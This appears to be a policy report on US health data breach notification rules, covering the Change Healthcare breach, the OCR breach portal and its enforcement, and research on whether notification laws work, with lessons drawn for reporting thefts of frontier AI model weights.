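If the schedules had listed 499 patients, just below the cut-off, the hospital would have had until 1 March 2014 to tell HHS, and its report of 31 January would have been a month early. It would not have had to tell the media, and only its letters to patients would have been late.

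The press notice seems to have had little effect. Dissent (2017), who writes about data breaches for DataBreaches.net, noted in *First HIPAA enforcement action for lack of timely breach notification* that the incident did not appear to have been in the news at the time. Dissent also found that OCR had listed the incident twice, under different dates.

PARCA eNews' *Lack of timely breach notification costs Presence Health $475,000* (2017) reports OCR's explanation that, in setting the payment, it weighed the importance of prompt reporting against the danger of discouraging reports altogether. An organisation that has already missed the deadline can still choose to say nothing, and a heavy penalty for lateness makes silence more attractive unless the penalty for concealment is even heavier. The same problem would arise with a developer that discovered an old theft of its weights.

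### Change Healthcare

The breach of Change Healthcare, the largest health breach on record, tested nearly every part of this system. The company, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes payments and prescriptions for thousands of health organisations. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote access portal that lacked multifactor authentication, SecurityWeek reported, and attacked the company with ransomware. The attack became public on 21 February and disrupted American health care for months.

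OCR opened an investigation on 13 March, before Change had filed a breach report or said whether the attackers had reached any patient data. In April Change estimated that the attack would affect a "substantial proportion of people in America", according to Krebs on Security (2024). On 1 May UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the figure was "maybe a third" of Americans, as HealthExec's *Six hospital groups urge UnitedHealth to take responsibility* reported.

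Change filed its report with OCR on 19 July, 149 days after the attack, and gave the number of people affected as 500. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* lists that report and the company's later updates.

| Date | Figure |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | 500 people affected |
| 22 October 2024 | About 100 million letters sent |
| 24 January 2025 | About 190 million people affected, 130 million letters sent |
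| 31 July 2025 | About 192.7 million people affected |

So the official count took more than 17 months to settle. The placeholder was particularly uninformative because Change filed it eleven weeks after Witty had given Congress a rough estimate. Even his estimate was far too low, since the settled count of 192.7 million is more than half the US population.

The October figure was a count of letters, but people treated it as a count of victims. In May 2025, *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) still gave the number of people affected as 100 million, almost four months after the company had raised its estimate to 190 million. The final total may include some people more than once. UnitedHealth told state attorneys general in July 2025 that removing every duplicate was not feasible, according to TechTarget's *Change Healthcare data breach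 victim count rises to 193 million* (2025).

### Who should have told the patients

While Change Healthcare was still investigating, hospitals and doctors were arguing about who had to notify patients. The health rule makes the covered entity responsible for notifying patients of a breach at its contractor. Applied literally, the rule required thousands of hospitals, clinics and pharmacies to notify patients about an attack on a company they did not control, using information that only the company had.

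The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) and the Federation of American Hospitals wrote to OCR on 21 March, arguing that only Change and UnitedHealth should notify. Otherwise, as Healthcare Dive summarised the letter, patients might get several notices about the same attack and become confused or needlessly worried. Medical groups made a more legalistic argument in the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Sign on Letter to HHS Secretary Regarding HIPAA related Reporting Requirements*, describing UnitedHealth as itself "the covered entity which experienced the breach". This argument had some merit, because a clearinghouse is itself a covered entity, even though it can also act as a contractor for others.

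There is also a case for having the client notify patients. Patients know their hospital, and many had presumably never heard of Change Healthcare. The company's *Notice of Data Breach* (2024), first posted on 20 June, had to begin by explaining what the company does and why it might hold the reader's information. HHS tells organisations to consider which of them has the relationship with the patient when deciding who should send the notice.

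On 19 April OCR answered that clients remained ultimately responsible but could delegate the letters to Change. Witty agreed on 1 May that UnitedHealth would send them. A week later, AHA (2024) reported that UnitedHealth still hadn't told OCR this, and hospital groups were pressing the company to make the commitment formal. On 31 May OCR clarified that only one organisation had to notify, and that clients would have no further duties if they made sure that Change notified properly. AHA welcomed this as what it had requested in March (*HHS says hospitals impacted by Change Healthcare cyberattack can delegate breach notifications*, 2024).

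The clarification did not satisfy the American Academy of Family Physicians and other provider groups. In a letter of 26 June, they contrasted two of OCR's statements (AAFP, 2024). OCR had said in one that clients who delegated would have no additional obligations, and in the other that they "remain responsible" for compliance. A small practice had no realistic way to supervise UnitedHealth's mailing, so its doctors understandably wanted something firmer.

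OCR also relaxed the deadline, saying it would not start counting a client's 60 days until the client had received the information it needed from Change or UnitedHealth. This was fair to the clients, who could not notify patients they couldn't identify. But it meant that the 60-day limit did little to cap how long patients waited, since the wait now depended on how quickly the contractor sorted through its files.

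### A clock for stolen weights

Much of the 60 days is for work that an AI developer would not have to do. A hospital must work out whose records the intruder reached, find those people's addresses and send each of them a letter. A developer would still have to investigate how the intruder got in and what they stole, which could take months if the intruder was skilled. But it could tell a regulator within days that someone had reached the servers holding a particular model, and that it did not yet know whether they had copied it.

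The health rule's record supports asking developers for an early, incomplete report, provided there is a second deadline for completing it. Old placeholders can sit uncorrected for years mainly because the health rule has no such deadline. The form should also let a developer write "unknown". Change Healthcare could have reported a breach of unknown size, or perhaps one affecting tens of millions of people, and either would have been more useful than the 500 it reported.

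A fixed outer limit also seems worth keeping alongside the instruction to report without unreasonable delay. OCR could show that Presence was late by counting days. If the rule had required only reasonable promptness, Presence could have argued that its mix-up was understandable, and the two sides might have disagreed indefinitely.

If a rule on weight theft copied the health rule's 500-person cut-off, the theft of a frontier model would go in the yearly log or not be reported at all, because the number of people affected on the day of the theft may be zero. Counting the model's users instead would not help much, since a developer's most capable model may be unreleased. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could probably do without a cut-off and read every report of a suspected weight theft as it arrived.

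A rule on weight theft would also need to settle in advance what happens when the theft occurs at a contractor. Cloud companies and other partners may hold copies of a model's weights, and the developer may be the last to learn that a copy has been stolen. If each company gets a full reporting period, the regulator might not hear about the theft until both periods have run out. A rule could instead start a single reporting period when either company discovers the intrusion, and require the contractor to report to both the regulator and the developer. The regulator might then receive two reports of the same theft, but unlike a patient who receives two breach letters, it should be able to work out that they describe one event.

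## The public breach portal and the investigations behind it

When an organisation reports a large health breach, HHS adds the organisation's name to its public breach portal and OCR opens an investigation. Reports of small breaches usually lead to neither. Researchers have learned a good deal from the portal, but the investigations are much less visible. They usually end with the organisation promising to improve, and very few end with it paying anything.

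### What the list contains

As HHS explained in 2009, the HITECH Act requires it to post a list of organisations whose breaches involve "more than 500" people. In practice, HHS lists breaches of 500 or more. The difference matters because many reports give exactly 500 as a placeholder. Congress later imposed the same duty for substance-use treatment records, which have their own page on the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Breach Portal*.

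Ignatovski (2026) downloaded the portal's records and described their fields in *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*. Each record gives the organisation's name, state and type, the number of people affected, the date of the report, the type of breach, the location of the data, and whether a contractor was involved. The organisation chooses one of five breach types: hacking or another IT incident, unauthorised access or disclosure, theft, loss, or improper disposal. It also chooses one main location, such as a network server, email, a laptop or paper, even if the breach involved several.

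The portal also has a field for a written description, but it can stay empty for a long time. Until it is filled in, a reader sees only a name, the number of people affected and a few labels, which don't explain how the intruder got in, which safeguard was missing or whether the organisation had broken any rule. Jiang and colleagues took their details from OCR's records where OCR had finished investigating, and had to search the web for the rest.

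### The "wall of shame"

Many people in the health industry call the portal the "wall of shame". At a House hearing in June 2017, Representative Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican and physician, criticised it as "unnecessarily punitive". An HHS security official replied that the health secretary, Tom Price, was reassessing the site, according to a Fierce Healthcare article reposted in *HHS is considering changes to OCR's 'wall of shame'* (Dissent, 2017).

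Burgess wanted to hold hospitals accountable "without defaming systems that may fall victim to large-scale ransomware attacks". He had in mind attacks like WannaCry, which had spread around the world the month before. NetSec.News' *HHS Considers Making Changes to the OCR Wall of Shame* also raised the objections that a hospital might stay on the list forever because of one employee's mistake, and that the prospect of an investigation might make organisations reluctant to report attacks.

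HHS relaunched the site on 25 July 2017 with a layout that made old breaches less prominent without removing them. According to Campus Safety's *HHS Revises HIPAA Breach Reporting Tool* (2017), the first tab lists breaches from the last 24 months that OCR is still investigating, while an archive tab holds all breaches that OCR has resolved or that are more than 24 months old, and now includes information on how cases ended. Price said the changes made the site "a more positive, relevant source of information", according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS updates OCR's data breach reporting tool*.

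Healthcare IT News' *HHS overhauls 'Wall of Shame' breach reporting website* reported that OCR's director, Roger Severino, defended publication by saying that timely information strengthens consumer trust. Keeping the old entries also has a practical use, because they let outsiders spot repeat breaches, which OCR was not reliably doing itself. In a survey for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *OCR Should Strengthen Its Followup of Breaches of Patient Health Information*, 39% of OCR staff said they rarely or never checked whether an organisation had reported a large breach before.

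The complaint about blameless victims is harder to assess. HIPAA Journal's *OCR Data Breach Portal Update Highlights Breaches Under Investigation* agreed with Burgess that many listed breaches involved no violation of HIPAA. But the inspector general found that, among breaches reported from 2009 to 2011, OCR had identified at least one violation in almost all of the large cases it had closed. Those violations did not necessarily cause the breaches. A hospital might have an out-of-date policy document, for example, but have been robbed by someone who would have got in anyway. Readers of the list can't tell that hospital from a careless one, at least while the case is open.

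### What researchers have found in it

Jiang and colleagues analysed 6,468 breaches that organisations reported between October 2009 and October 2024. Hacking and other IT incidents rose from 4% of breaches in 2010 to 81% in 2024. Ransomware rose from none in 2010 to 31% of breaches in 2021, and accounted for 39% of the records affected over the full period.

The form has no category for ransomware, so the researchers identified it themselves by looking for mentions of ransom demands, cryptocurrency payments, encrypted systems or known criminal groups. Their method seems to have worked fairly well for older cases. They found 30 ransomware attacks in 2016 and 203 in 2020, while an OCR official gave figures of 36 and 199 to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, for its *Electronic Health Information* (2022). The recent figures look less reliable because the researchers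 relied mainly on web searches for some years, including 2024. Ransomware's share apparently fell to 11% that year, but some of the fall may just reflect missing descriptions. The researchers recommended adding a mandatory ransomware field to the form.

Ignatovski used the list to study contractors' involvement in the 6,612 breaches reported up to the end of 2025. Contractors were involved in 22.1% of breaches from 2009 to 2013, 20.9% from 2014 to 2019, and 36.6% from 2020 onwards. They were involved in 43 of the 67 largest breaches, partly because one contractor may hold data for many hospitals.

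Ignatovski found no detectable drop in contractors' involvement in breaches after they became directly liable in 2013. This is weak evidence that the change failed, because contractors were handling more and more patient data over these years, so a flat share of breaches might even have been an improvement. The list can't be used to settle the question because it doesn't record how large each organisation was, how much data it held or what security it used.

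### A gap in the data

Ignatovski's figures for the last two years are surprisingly low, possibly because of the 2017 redesign. The table compares the two studies' breach counts by year of report.

| Year | Jiang and colleagues | Ignatovski |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 715 | 715 |
| 2022 | 720 | 719 |
| 2023 | 745 | 741 |
| 2024 | 566 (to 31 October) | 535 |
| 2025 | Not covered | 178 |

Ignatovski attributes the low count for 2025 to delays in reporting and posting. Delays can't explain the low count for 2024, since Jiang and colleagues had already found 566 breaches by that October. OCR received 742 reports of large breaches that year. The two studies agree closely until the end of 2023, almost exactly 24 months before Ignatovski's data end. Most likely, Ignatovski downloaded only the archive tab and so missed newer cases that OCR was still investigating.

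If so, the missing cases include the largest breach on record, Change Healthcare's, which affected about 193 million people. Ignatovski's total for all years is about 638 million. Subtracting the two studies' figures for 2023 and earlier leaves roughly 59 million for 2024 and 2025 together, too few to include Change's breach. OCR counts Change's report among those from contractors, so adding it would raise the contractors' share of everyone affected from about 45% to about 58%.

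Even complete downloads can differ, because organisations keep revising their numbers. Jiang and colleagues counted 166.5 million affected records in the reports from 2023. Ignatovski's later download shows 183 million people affected that year, from four fewer breaches. OCR's annual reports also count breaches by the year they happened, so they list 663 breaches for 2024, although OCR received 742 reports of large breaches that year.

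The organisations also choose the labels themselves. A hospital might report a stolen email password as either hacking or unauthorised access, and someone reading the list couldn't tell the difference. More hacking reports could partly mean that hospitals have become better at noticing hackers. A rise from 4% to 81% is too large for better detection alone to explain, but smaller changes in these figures deserve some caution.

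### What a listing sets off

According to GAO, OCR sends each report of a large breach to one of its regional offices, where investigators may request documents, interview staff or visit the site. They look at the organisation's overall compliance with HIPAA, so a report about one stolen password can lead to questions about years of neglected security.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) closed 797 of these compliance reviews in 2024, 785 of which had begun with a breach report. It gives the results in its annual compliance report.

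| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action | 670 | 84% |
| Technical assistance (advice on how to comply) | 63 | 8% |
| Not enough evidence of a violation | 44 | 6% |
| No jurisdiction | 20 | 3% |

"Corrective action" may mean that OCR made a hospital rewrite its policies, but HHS also uses the term for some cases in which the organisation had already fixed the problem before reporting the breach. We therefore can't tell from the 84% figure how often OCR made an organisation change anything.

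In more serious cases OCR proposes a settlement, called a resolution agreement. The organisation pays less than the penalty it might otherwise face and usually accepts a corrective action plan. A typical plan requires it to analyse its security risks, draw up measures to reduce them, revise its policies and train its staff, while OCR monitors the work for one to three years. If the two sides can't agree, OCR can impose a civil money penalty, which the organisation can contest at a hearing. An OCR official told GAO in 2022 that OCR had imposed only seven such penalties since enforcement began, but it imposed four in breach cases in 2024.

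### Few penalties, and late ones

OCR closed 785 breach investigations in 2024, and 12 of them, about 1.5%, led to a payment. The payments totaled $7.8 million, with a median of about $289,000. They ranged from $10,000 for a surgical practice in Michigan to $3 million for Solara Medical Supplies, a California company that had also notified people late.

This averages about $10,000 per case across all 785 cases. GAO quotes an IBM estimate that the average health care breach cost $9.23 million in 2021. IBM's average is probably too high for a typical small clinic, but the comparison suggests that OCR's penalties are a small part of the losses most organisations risk from a breach. A corrective action plan may well be more burdensome than the accompanying payment.

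The payments also come late. Eight of the twelve cases took more than five years from the first breach report or the start of the investigation, according to case summaries from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR). Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota reported a ransomware attack in July 2017 and settled in May 2024. Under the 24-month rule, its entry would have moved to the archive in 2019, almost five years before OCR finished. A reader who looks only at the first tab will therefore underestimate the backlog.

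Slow investigations are an old problem. In *Many HHS investigations still open years later*, Dissent (2014) looked up the largest breaches then on the list and apparently found no completed investigation for any of them. In 2024 OCR closed more breach investigations than it received reports of large breaches, so its backlog does not seem to have been growing. But it started no audits that year because it lacked the money, even though the HITECH Act requires periodic ones. Audits could let OCR find poor security before a breach. Without them, it mostly examines organisations after a breach report or a complaint, so it may never contact a hospital with poor security that has had no breach or has not reported one.

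Keeping quiet carries some risk. In 2017, OCR opened a review of Heritage Valley Health System, a Pennsylvania hospital group, because of media reports about a security incident. The group paid $950,000 in 2024.

### What the auditors criticised

The inspector general's main concern was whether OCR followed up. In 23% of the closed large cases where OCR had found a violation, its records of the corrective action were incomplete. OCR also kept small breaches out of its case-tracking system, which made it hard to spot organisations with repeated small breaches. OCR accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations. According to the medical coders' association AAPC, an earlier GAO review had also found that OCR sometimes closed cases before corrective action was complete and didn't follow up.

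GAO's 2022 review was milder. It surveyed health organisations about the reporting process, sending questions to more than 48,000 people and getting 141 complete responses in under two weeks. Respondents generally found reporting efficient but complained about communication with OCR, according to the trade publication SC Media. So few responses are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. GAO's only recommendation was that OCR set up a way for organisations to give feedback. GAO closed it in February 2023, after OCR added a contact address to its automatic replies and assigned an employee to the mailbox.

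### Credit for good security

In January 2021, Congress responded to part of the complaint about punishing victims by passing a law that requires HHS to consider, when enforcing HIPAA, whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place. A hospital that suffers a breach despite good security can therefore argue for more lenient treatment, but the law does not remove its name from the public portal.

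Treating careful victims more leniently than careless ones is sensible, because it gives organisations more reason to be careful and to document their security before anything goes wrong. But the benefit is probably small when so few investigations lead to a payment. In eleven of the twelve breach cases that ended in payment in 2024, OCR found that the organisation had failed to carry out a proper risk analysis, so most of them would have had little good practice to point to. Checking for these practices also takes investigators' time. Lopez reports in *OCR’s HIPAA Compliance and Data Breaches Annual Report* that OCR told Congress the law had added substantially to its work without any extra money.

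### What other hospitals can learn

When HHS relaunched the portal in 2017, it said the site would educate the industry about breaches and could help organisations improve their security (announcement reprinted by the blog beSpacific). That claim was more plausible in the portal's early years. In 2010, 68% of the listed breaches were thefts, and an entry reading "theft, laptop" suggests an obvious remedy, encrypting laptops.

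Today's typical entry is much less helpful. Of the large breaches in 2024, 81% were hacking or IT incidents and 63% involved network servers. Other hospitals presumably already know that hackers attack servers. They need different defences against the use of a stolen password, an unpatched program or a contractor's account, but the entry doesn't show which of these the hackers used.

OCR does learn such things from its investigations. Its report for 2024 describes default passwords on system accounts, shared administrator accounts, and networks with few barriers to an intruder already inside. It also describes risk assessments that covered business software but overlooked backup and email servers. Other hospitals could use this kind of information, but OCR publishes it in summary form and long after the events. BenefitsLink's *HHS OCR Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected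 Health* (2026) listed the report on 2023 breaches as new on 21 April 2026, nearly 28 months after 2023 ended.

Faster and more detailed publication might still have done little to improve security. An OCR official told GAO in 2022 that a lack of multifactor authentication was a common factor in breaches, and OCR devoted a newsletter to the subject in 2023. In 2024 its investigators still often found organisations that had added multifactor authentication only after an attack. These organisations could easily have known what to do. They may have lacked money or staff, or not expected to be attacked, and a longer entry about someone else's breach would not have changed that.

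Developers of frontier models have more security staff than a small clinic and would probably make better use of the details of a breach. They would need to know how the intruder reached the weights and which safeguard failed, not just the victim's name, soon enough to check their own systems for the same weakness. A reporting rule could require the victim to give the regulator that information and require the regulator to warn the other developers within days, whether or not it publishes the victim's name.

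## What mandatory notification has measurably changed

Researchers have tested whether breach notification reduces harm to victims, raises spending on security and makes breaches rarer. They have also looked for side effects, particularly in hospitals. Very little of the evidence on benefits comes from the health rule itself. The rule took effect nationwide in September 2009, so no states were left without it for comparison. States adopted their own, more general laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, and the most informative studies use those differences in timing.

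### Identity theft after the state laws

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, carried out the best-known of these studies. They collected identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. They then compared the change in complaints after a state's law took effect with the change over the same period in states that had no law yet, adjusting for unemployment, income, population and complaints about other kinds of fraud. The published estimate was a reduction of about 6.1%, as cited by Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*

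The estimated reduction in identity theft grew between drafts of the study. An early version, with data up to 2007, put the average reduction at 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. HP Labs' blog post *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quoted the researchers' conclusion at the time that the effect was not statistically significant. A later draft, with data to the end of 2009, gave 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The extra data probably explain much of the difference, because most of the 36 states with laws at the end of 2007 had had them for two years or less. The result also depends on the measure. When Romanosky and colleagues used thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant.

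The 5.7% fall also covers identity theft of every kind. The draft describes it as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the researchers could not separate those thefts from the rest. In the surveys they cite, companies were the source in between 12% and 35% of cases, and many victims did not know the source. If the laws could prevent only thefts that began with a company, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean that they prevented between a sixth and nearly half of those thefts. That seems a lot for a disclosure law to achieve, so the estimate may include the effect of other improvements that happened around the same time.

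Other problems could make the laws look weaker than they are. A new law might prompt more victims to complain, although the researchers adjusted for newspaper coverage of identity theft and got similar results. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects its customers in states without such a law.

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also compared states before and after their laws, but found no longer-term fall in the misuse of data after breaches, whatever the type of firm, breach or law. They describe these results as precise, meaning that the estimates are close to zero and a large benefit is unlikely.

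Both studies compare states that adopted notification laws at different times. This method can use early adopters as the baseline for later ones, which distorts the estimate if a law's effect changes over time.

### Which provisions seem to matter

Kesari used a newer method that mostly avoids this problem. For a state that adopts a provision, the method builds an artificial twin, a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity theft figures followed the same path. The effect is the gap that opens between the state and its twin afterwards. Kesari applied this to FTC complaints since 2000 and estimated the effect of each provision separately:

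- Requiring organisations to notify a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10%.
- Applying the notification duty to encrypted data also reduced them by about 10%.
- The basic duty to tell the people affected, and a right for them to sue, each had a smaller effect, of about 3% to 5%.
- Requiring notice even when the organisation had concluded that the risk was low increased reports by about 5%.

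The results on encryption and low-risk breaches both raise doubts about the health rule, which exempts properly encrypted data and, through its 2013 presumption, makes hospitals report many events that probably harmed nobody. The extra letters may have led people to ignore breach letters altogether, as commenters warned HHS in 2009. A more innocent explanation is that extra letters lead people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using a count of reports.

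The 10% figure for regulators also needs caution, because states that added this requirement may have tightened enforcement in other ways at the same time, and the estimate would then include the effects of those changes. Romanosky and colleagues grouped several strict provisions together and found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones.

Kesari concluded that provisions helping consumers limit the damage had the largest effects, and that provisions meant to hurt an organisation's reputation might backfire. Notice to a regulator is hard to classify as either, because a regulator can recover money for consumers but can also investigate the organisation. An organisation may improve its security to avoid an investigation. Only the threat of investigation would work for a theft of model weights that has no identifiable victims.

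*Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?* (Kesari, 2022) comes closer to health care. It examines complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after California introduced new notification standards in 2016. Complaints about medical identity theft fell by 3.5 per 100,000 people compared with a model of California built from other states' data. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single state, and other changes there around 2016 could have contributed.

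### What people do with the letter

A letter can protect someone only if they act on it, and the available figures suggest that many people don't. They are also nearly twenty years old. Romanosky and colleagues cite three of them:

- After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.
- In a 2007 study, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters.
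- In a 2008 survey, 77% of respondents said they were concerned about losing personal information, but only 47% had used free or subsidised monitoring.

Some of this inaction is reasonable, because most people whose records leak never become victims of identity theft, and precautions take time. People also tend to underestimate their own risk and put off dealing with it. These figures also don't count people who only watched their bank statements more closely.

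Notification fatigue, in which people stop responding as letters pile up, is plausible, but none of these studies measured it directly. Romanosky and colleagues saw a possible sign of it. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 3.1% one year after adoption, while the estimated reduction at 18 months was 2.4% and not statistically significant. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the apparent fading could easily be noise. Kesari's result on low-risk breaches is somewhat better evidence for fatigue, although the other explanation could also account for it.

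Comparing victims' losses is another way to test whether breach letters help. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) used six waves of a national survey, covering 41,091 victims of identity theft, to estimate the cost to each victim in lost money, time, legal help and health care. It compared victims who had received a breach notice with those who had not.

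| Year | Average cost, notified victims | Average cost, other victims |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $429 | $717 |
| 2012 | $228 | $750 |
| 2014 | $1,163 | $466 |
| 2016 | $219 | $199 |
| 2018 | $198 | $205 |
| 2021 | $222 | $223 |

*Costs in 2021 dollars.*

Theft victims who had received a breach notification letter lost less than other victims in 2008 and 2012, far more in 2014, and about the same since 2016, so the letters do not appear to have reliably limited the damage. Alkarmi and colleagues suggest that early warnings might explain the lower costs, but also note that a notified victim's theft may have been unrelated to the breach in the letter.

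The comparison does not fairly test whether notification letters help, because it includes only people who became victims. It leaves out anyone who froze their credit after a letter and avoided identity theft. Notified victims may also have had more sensitive information leaked than other victims. Among notified victims in 2021, those whose Social Security numbers had leaked lost an average of $337, compared with $156 for the others.

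### Whether exposure hurts

The argument that notification improves security depends on the announcement costing the organisation something. Some costs are certain, but it is less clear that customers leave. *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019) reports that a breach affecting 500 patients cost a hospital about $200,000 on average for the investigation, letters, public relations, credit monitoring, lawyers and fines.

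*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers punished Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, after criminals stole 56 million payment card numbers from it in 2014. Every store belonged to the same company, so the study used 20 weeks of debit card sales to compare 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's. The study found no such difference, and suggested that notification laws may therefore be ineffective.

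That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The standard error on the sales estimate is about 9%, so a fall of as much as 16% would be within the margin of error. The store-visit estimate is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design would also miss a loss of customers spread equally across all Home Depot stores. The journalist Brian Krebs broke the news, apparently before the company had noticed the theft, so the study tested the effect of bad publicity, not of a legal notice. Still, a loss of customers large enough to frighten other retailers would probably have shown up in these figures.

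Investors do not seem to punish companies for long either. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, then recovered. *Regulation of data breach publication* (Bohn and Schiereck, 2022) studied health companies' announcements under the HITECH Act and found that investors' reactions were highly specific. Most American hospitals are non-profit or public, so they have no share price.

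Choi and Johnson cite research linking breaches to fewer outpatient visits and admissions in the long run. Hospitals seem to fear losing patients when a breach becomes public, but they may respond by spending on their image as well as, or instead of, security. *Understanding the relationship between data breaches and hospital advertising expenditures* compared 72 hospitals that had suffered breaches with a larger control group, and found that a breach was associated with 64% more spending on advertising. This estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 7% to 252%, and hospitals planning a big campaign may differ from others in many ways.

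### Lawsuits after a notice

People who receive a breach notice also learn that they might have a reason to sue. Kesari estimates that identity theft reports fell by 3% to 5% under laws that let victims sue. This is the closest measure here of whether the threat of a lawsuit works, although it covers the right to sue and not the lawsuits themselves. Plaintiffs often struggle to show that a breach caused them a loss that a court can compensate, which limits the threat.

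Large settlements give some idea of how much of the damage organisations pay for. Alkarmi and colleagues compared the settlements for three breaches with the estimated costs to identity theft victims. Their low estimate was five times the settlement for the payment processor Heartland in 2009, and 16 times the settlement for the retailer Target in 2013. For the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, they estimated costs between $264 million and $1.72 billion, against a settlement of up to $700 million. These estimates are fairly rough because they depend on a model that links breaches to later identity thefts, with interpolated figures for the months between surveys. They suggest that companies used to pay for only a small part of the harm, and that Equifax may have paid for much more of it.

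### Security investment

There is little evidence that notification laws increase security spending. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 report on chief security officers' views as a sign that firms were investing more after the laws, but security officers have an interest in saying so.

Software updates are a better measure, since outsiders can check them whether or not a company has reported a breach. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) describes a study by Raviv Murciano-Goroff that used archived data to reconstruct when about 214,000 companies updated their web servers and applied security patches, before and after California's law. It cites the study as some evidence of the laws' long-term effects. But a company can keep its web servers up to date and neglect its other systems, so even a clear improvement in patching would be weak evidence that patient records were more secure.

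Hospitals do change their systems after a breach. The theory behind notification also assumes that hospitals without a breach spend money to avoid having to announce one, but none of the hospital studies here measures that. Higher spending would not guarantee fewer breaches either. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which security investment reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones, which attract more sophisticated hackers. They also cite a study in which firms improved their security after being told of their weaknesses. Such private warnings do not rely on public embarrassment, and a regulator could provide them using what it learns from breach reports.

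### Why breach counts cannot settle the question

Greenwood and Vaaler found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed notification laws. Breaches in the health sector have also risen for most of the time the health rule has been in force. These counts can't show that notification has failed to prevent breaches.

The main problem is that the law changes what gets counted. Suppose that companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 20 of them. Because of a new law, they improve their security, so the true number falls to 90, and they have to disclose 70. The published count rises from 20 to 70 even though there are fewer breaches. Romanosky and colleagues expected this distortion, so they studied identity theft instead of breaches. The distortion also makes Greenwood and Vaaler's finding on the number of breaches less informative than their finding on misuse.

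Several other things changed in health care at the same time. The HITECH Act also paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, which gave hackers much more data to steal. Ransomware gave criminals a way to make money directly from hospitals. Hospital mergers also contributed. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) found that breaches at merging hospitals more than doubled in the two years after the merger, perhaps because combining two computer systems creates weaknesses.

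A falling count would be no better evidence of success. Breach incidents fell 10.6% in 2025, and the number of records affected fell 84%, to about 46 million, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Most of the drop in records occurred because 2025 had no breach as large as the 2024 one at Change Healthcare. Excluding that breach, the number fell by about half. Security experts credited hospitals' closer attention to their contractors, and the notification rule had not changed.

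### Heart-attack care after a breach

The most worrying side effect in this literature is slower care and higher mortality among heart-attack patients after a hospital breach. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) matched the federal list of breaches to quality data from 3,025 hospitals for 2012 to 2016, and compared hospitals before and after a breach with hospitals that had none. In the three years after a breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, the test that detects a heart attack. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. Heart-attack mortality had been falling by about 0.4 points a year, so an increase of that size would cancel most of a year's progress.

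The researchers blame the security measures that hospitals introduce after a breach. Extra logins and automatic time-outs can slow down a doctor who needs a record urgently, as Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) explains. The types of breach offer some support for this, since only 23 of the 264 breaches in Choi and Johnson's working paper, which used slightly earlier data, were hacking or IT incidents. A lost laptop or a nosy employee would hardly delay an electrocardiogram, so the cause is more likely to be something that happened afterwards.

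The evidence has serious weaknesses. The researchers did not observe which security measures each hospital introduced. The working paper uses three-year averages for mortality, which makes it harder to separate deaths before a breach from deaths after it. Choi and Johnson also chose heart attacks over pneumonia and heart failure partly because a preliminary analysis had shown a link with breaches. They also gave sensible medical reasons, but choosing an outcome after seeing a correlation makes a false positive more likely.

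A more recent study, *Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality* (Chen, Chou and Peng, 2025), found the opposite in almost 1.3 million emergency admissions in Florida from 2013 to 2017. After a breach, patients moved from the emergency department to a hospital bed about half an hour sooner, and the in-hospital death rate among heart-attack patients fell by one percentage point. The hospitals' information systems also improved, which could explain the better care. The study used detailed patient records but covered only 12 hospitals, so a few unusually well-run ones could have produced the result.

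When a breach involves an attack, the attack itself can kill people. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked ransomware attacks to Medicare claims. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34% to 38%. This harm comes from doctors losing access to their systems, so it would occur whether or not anyone was notified of the breach.

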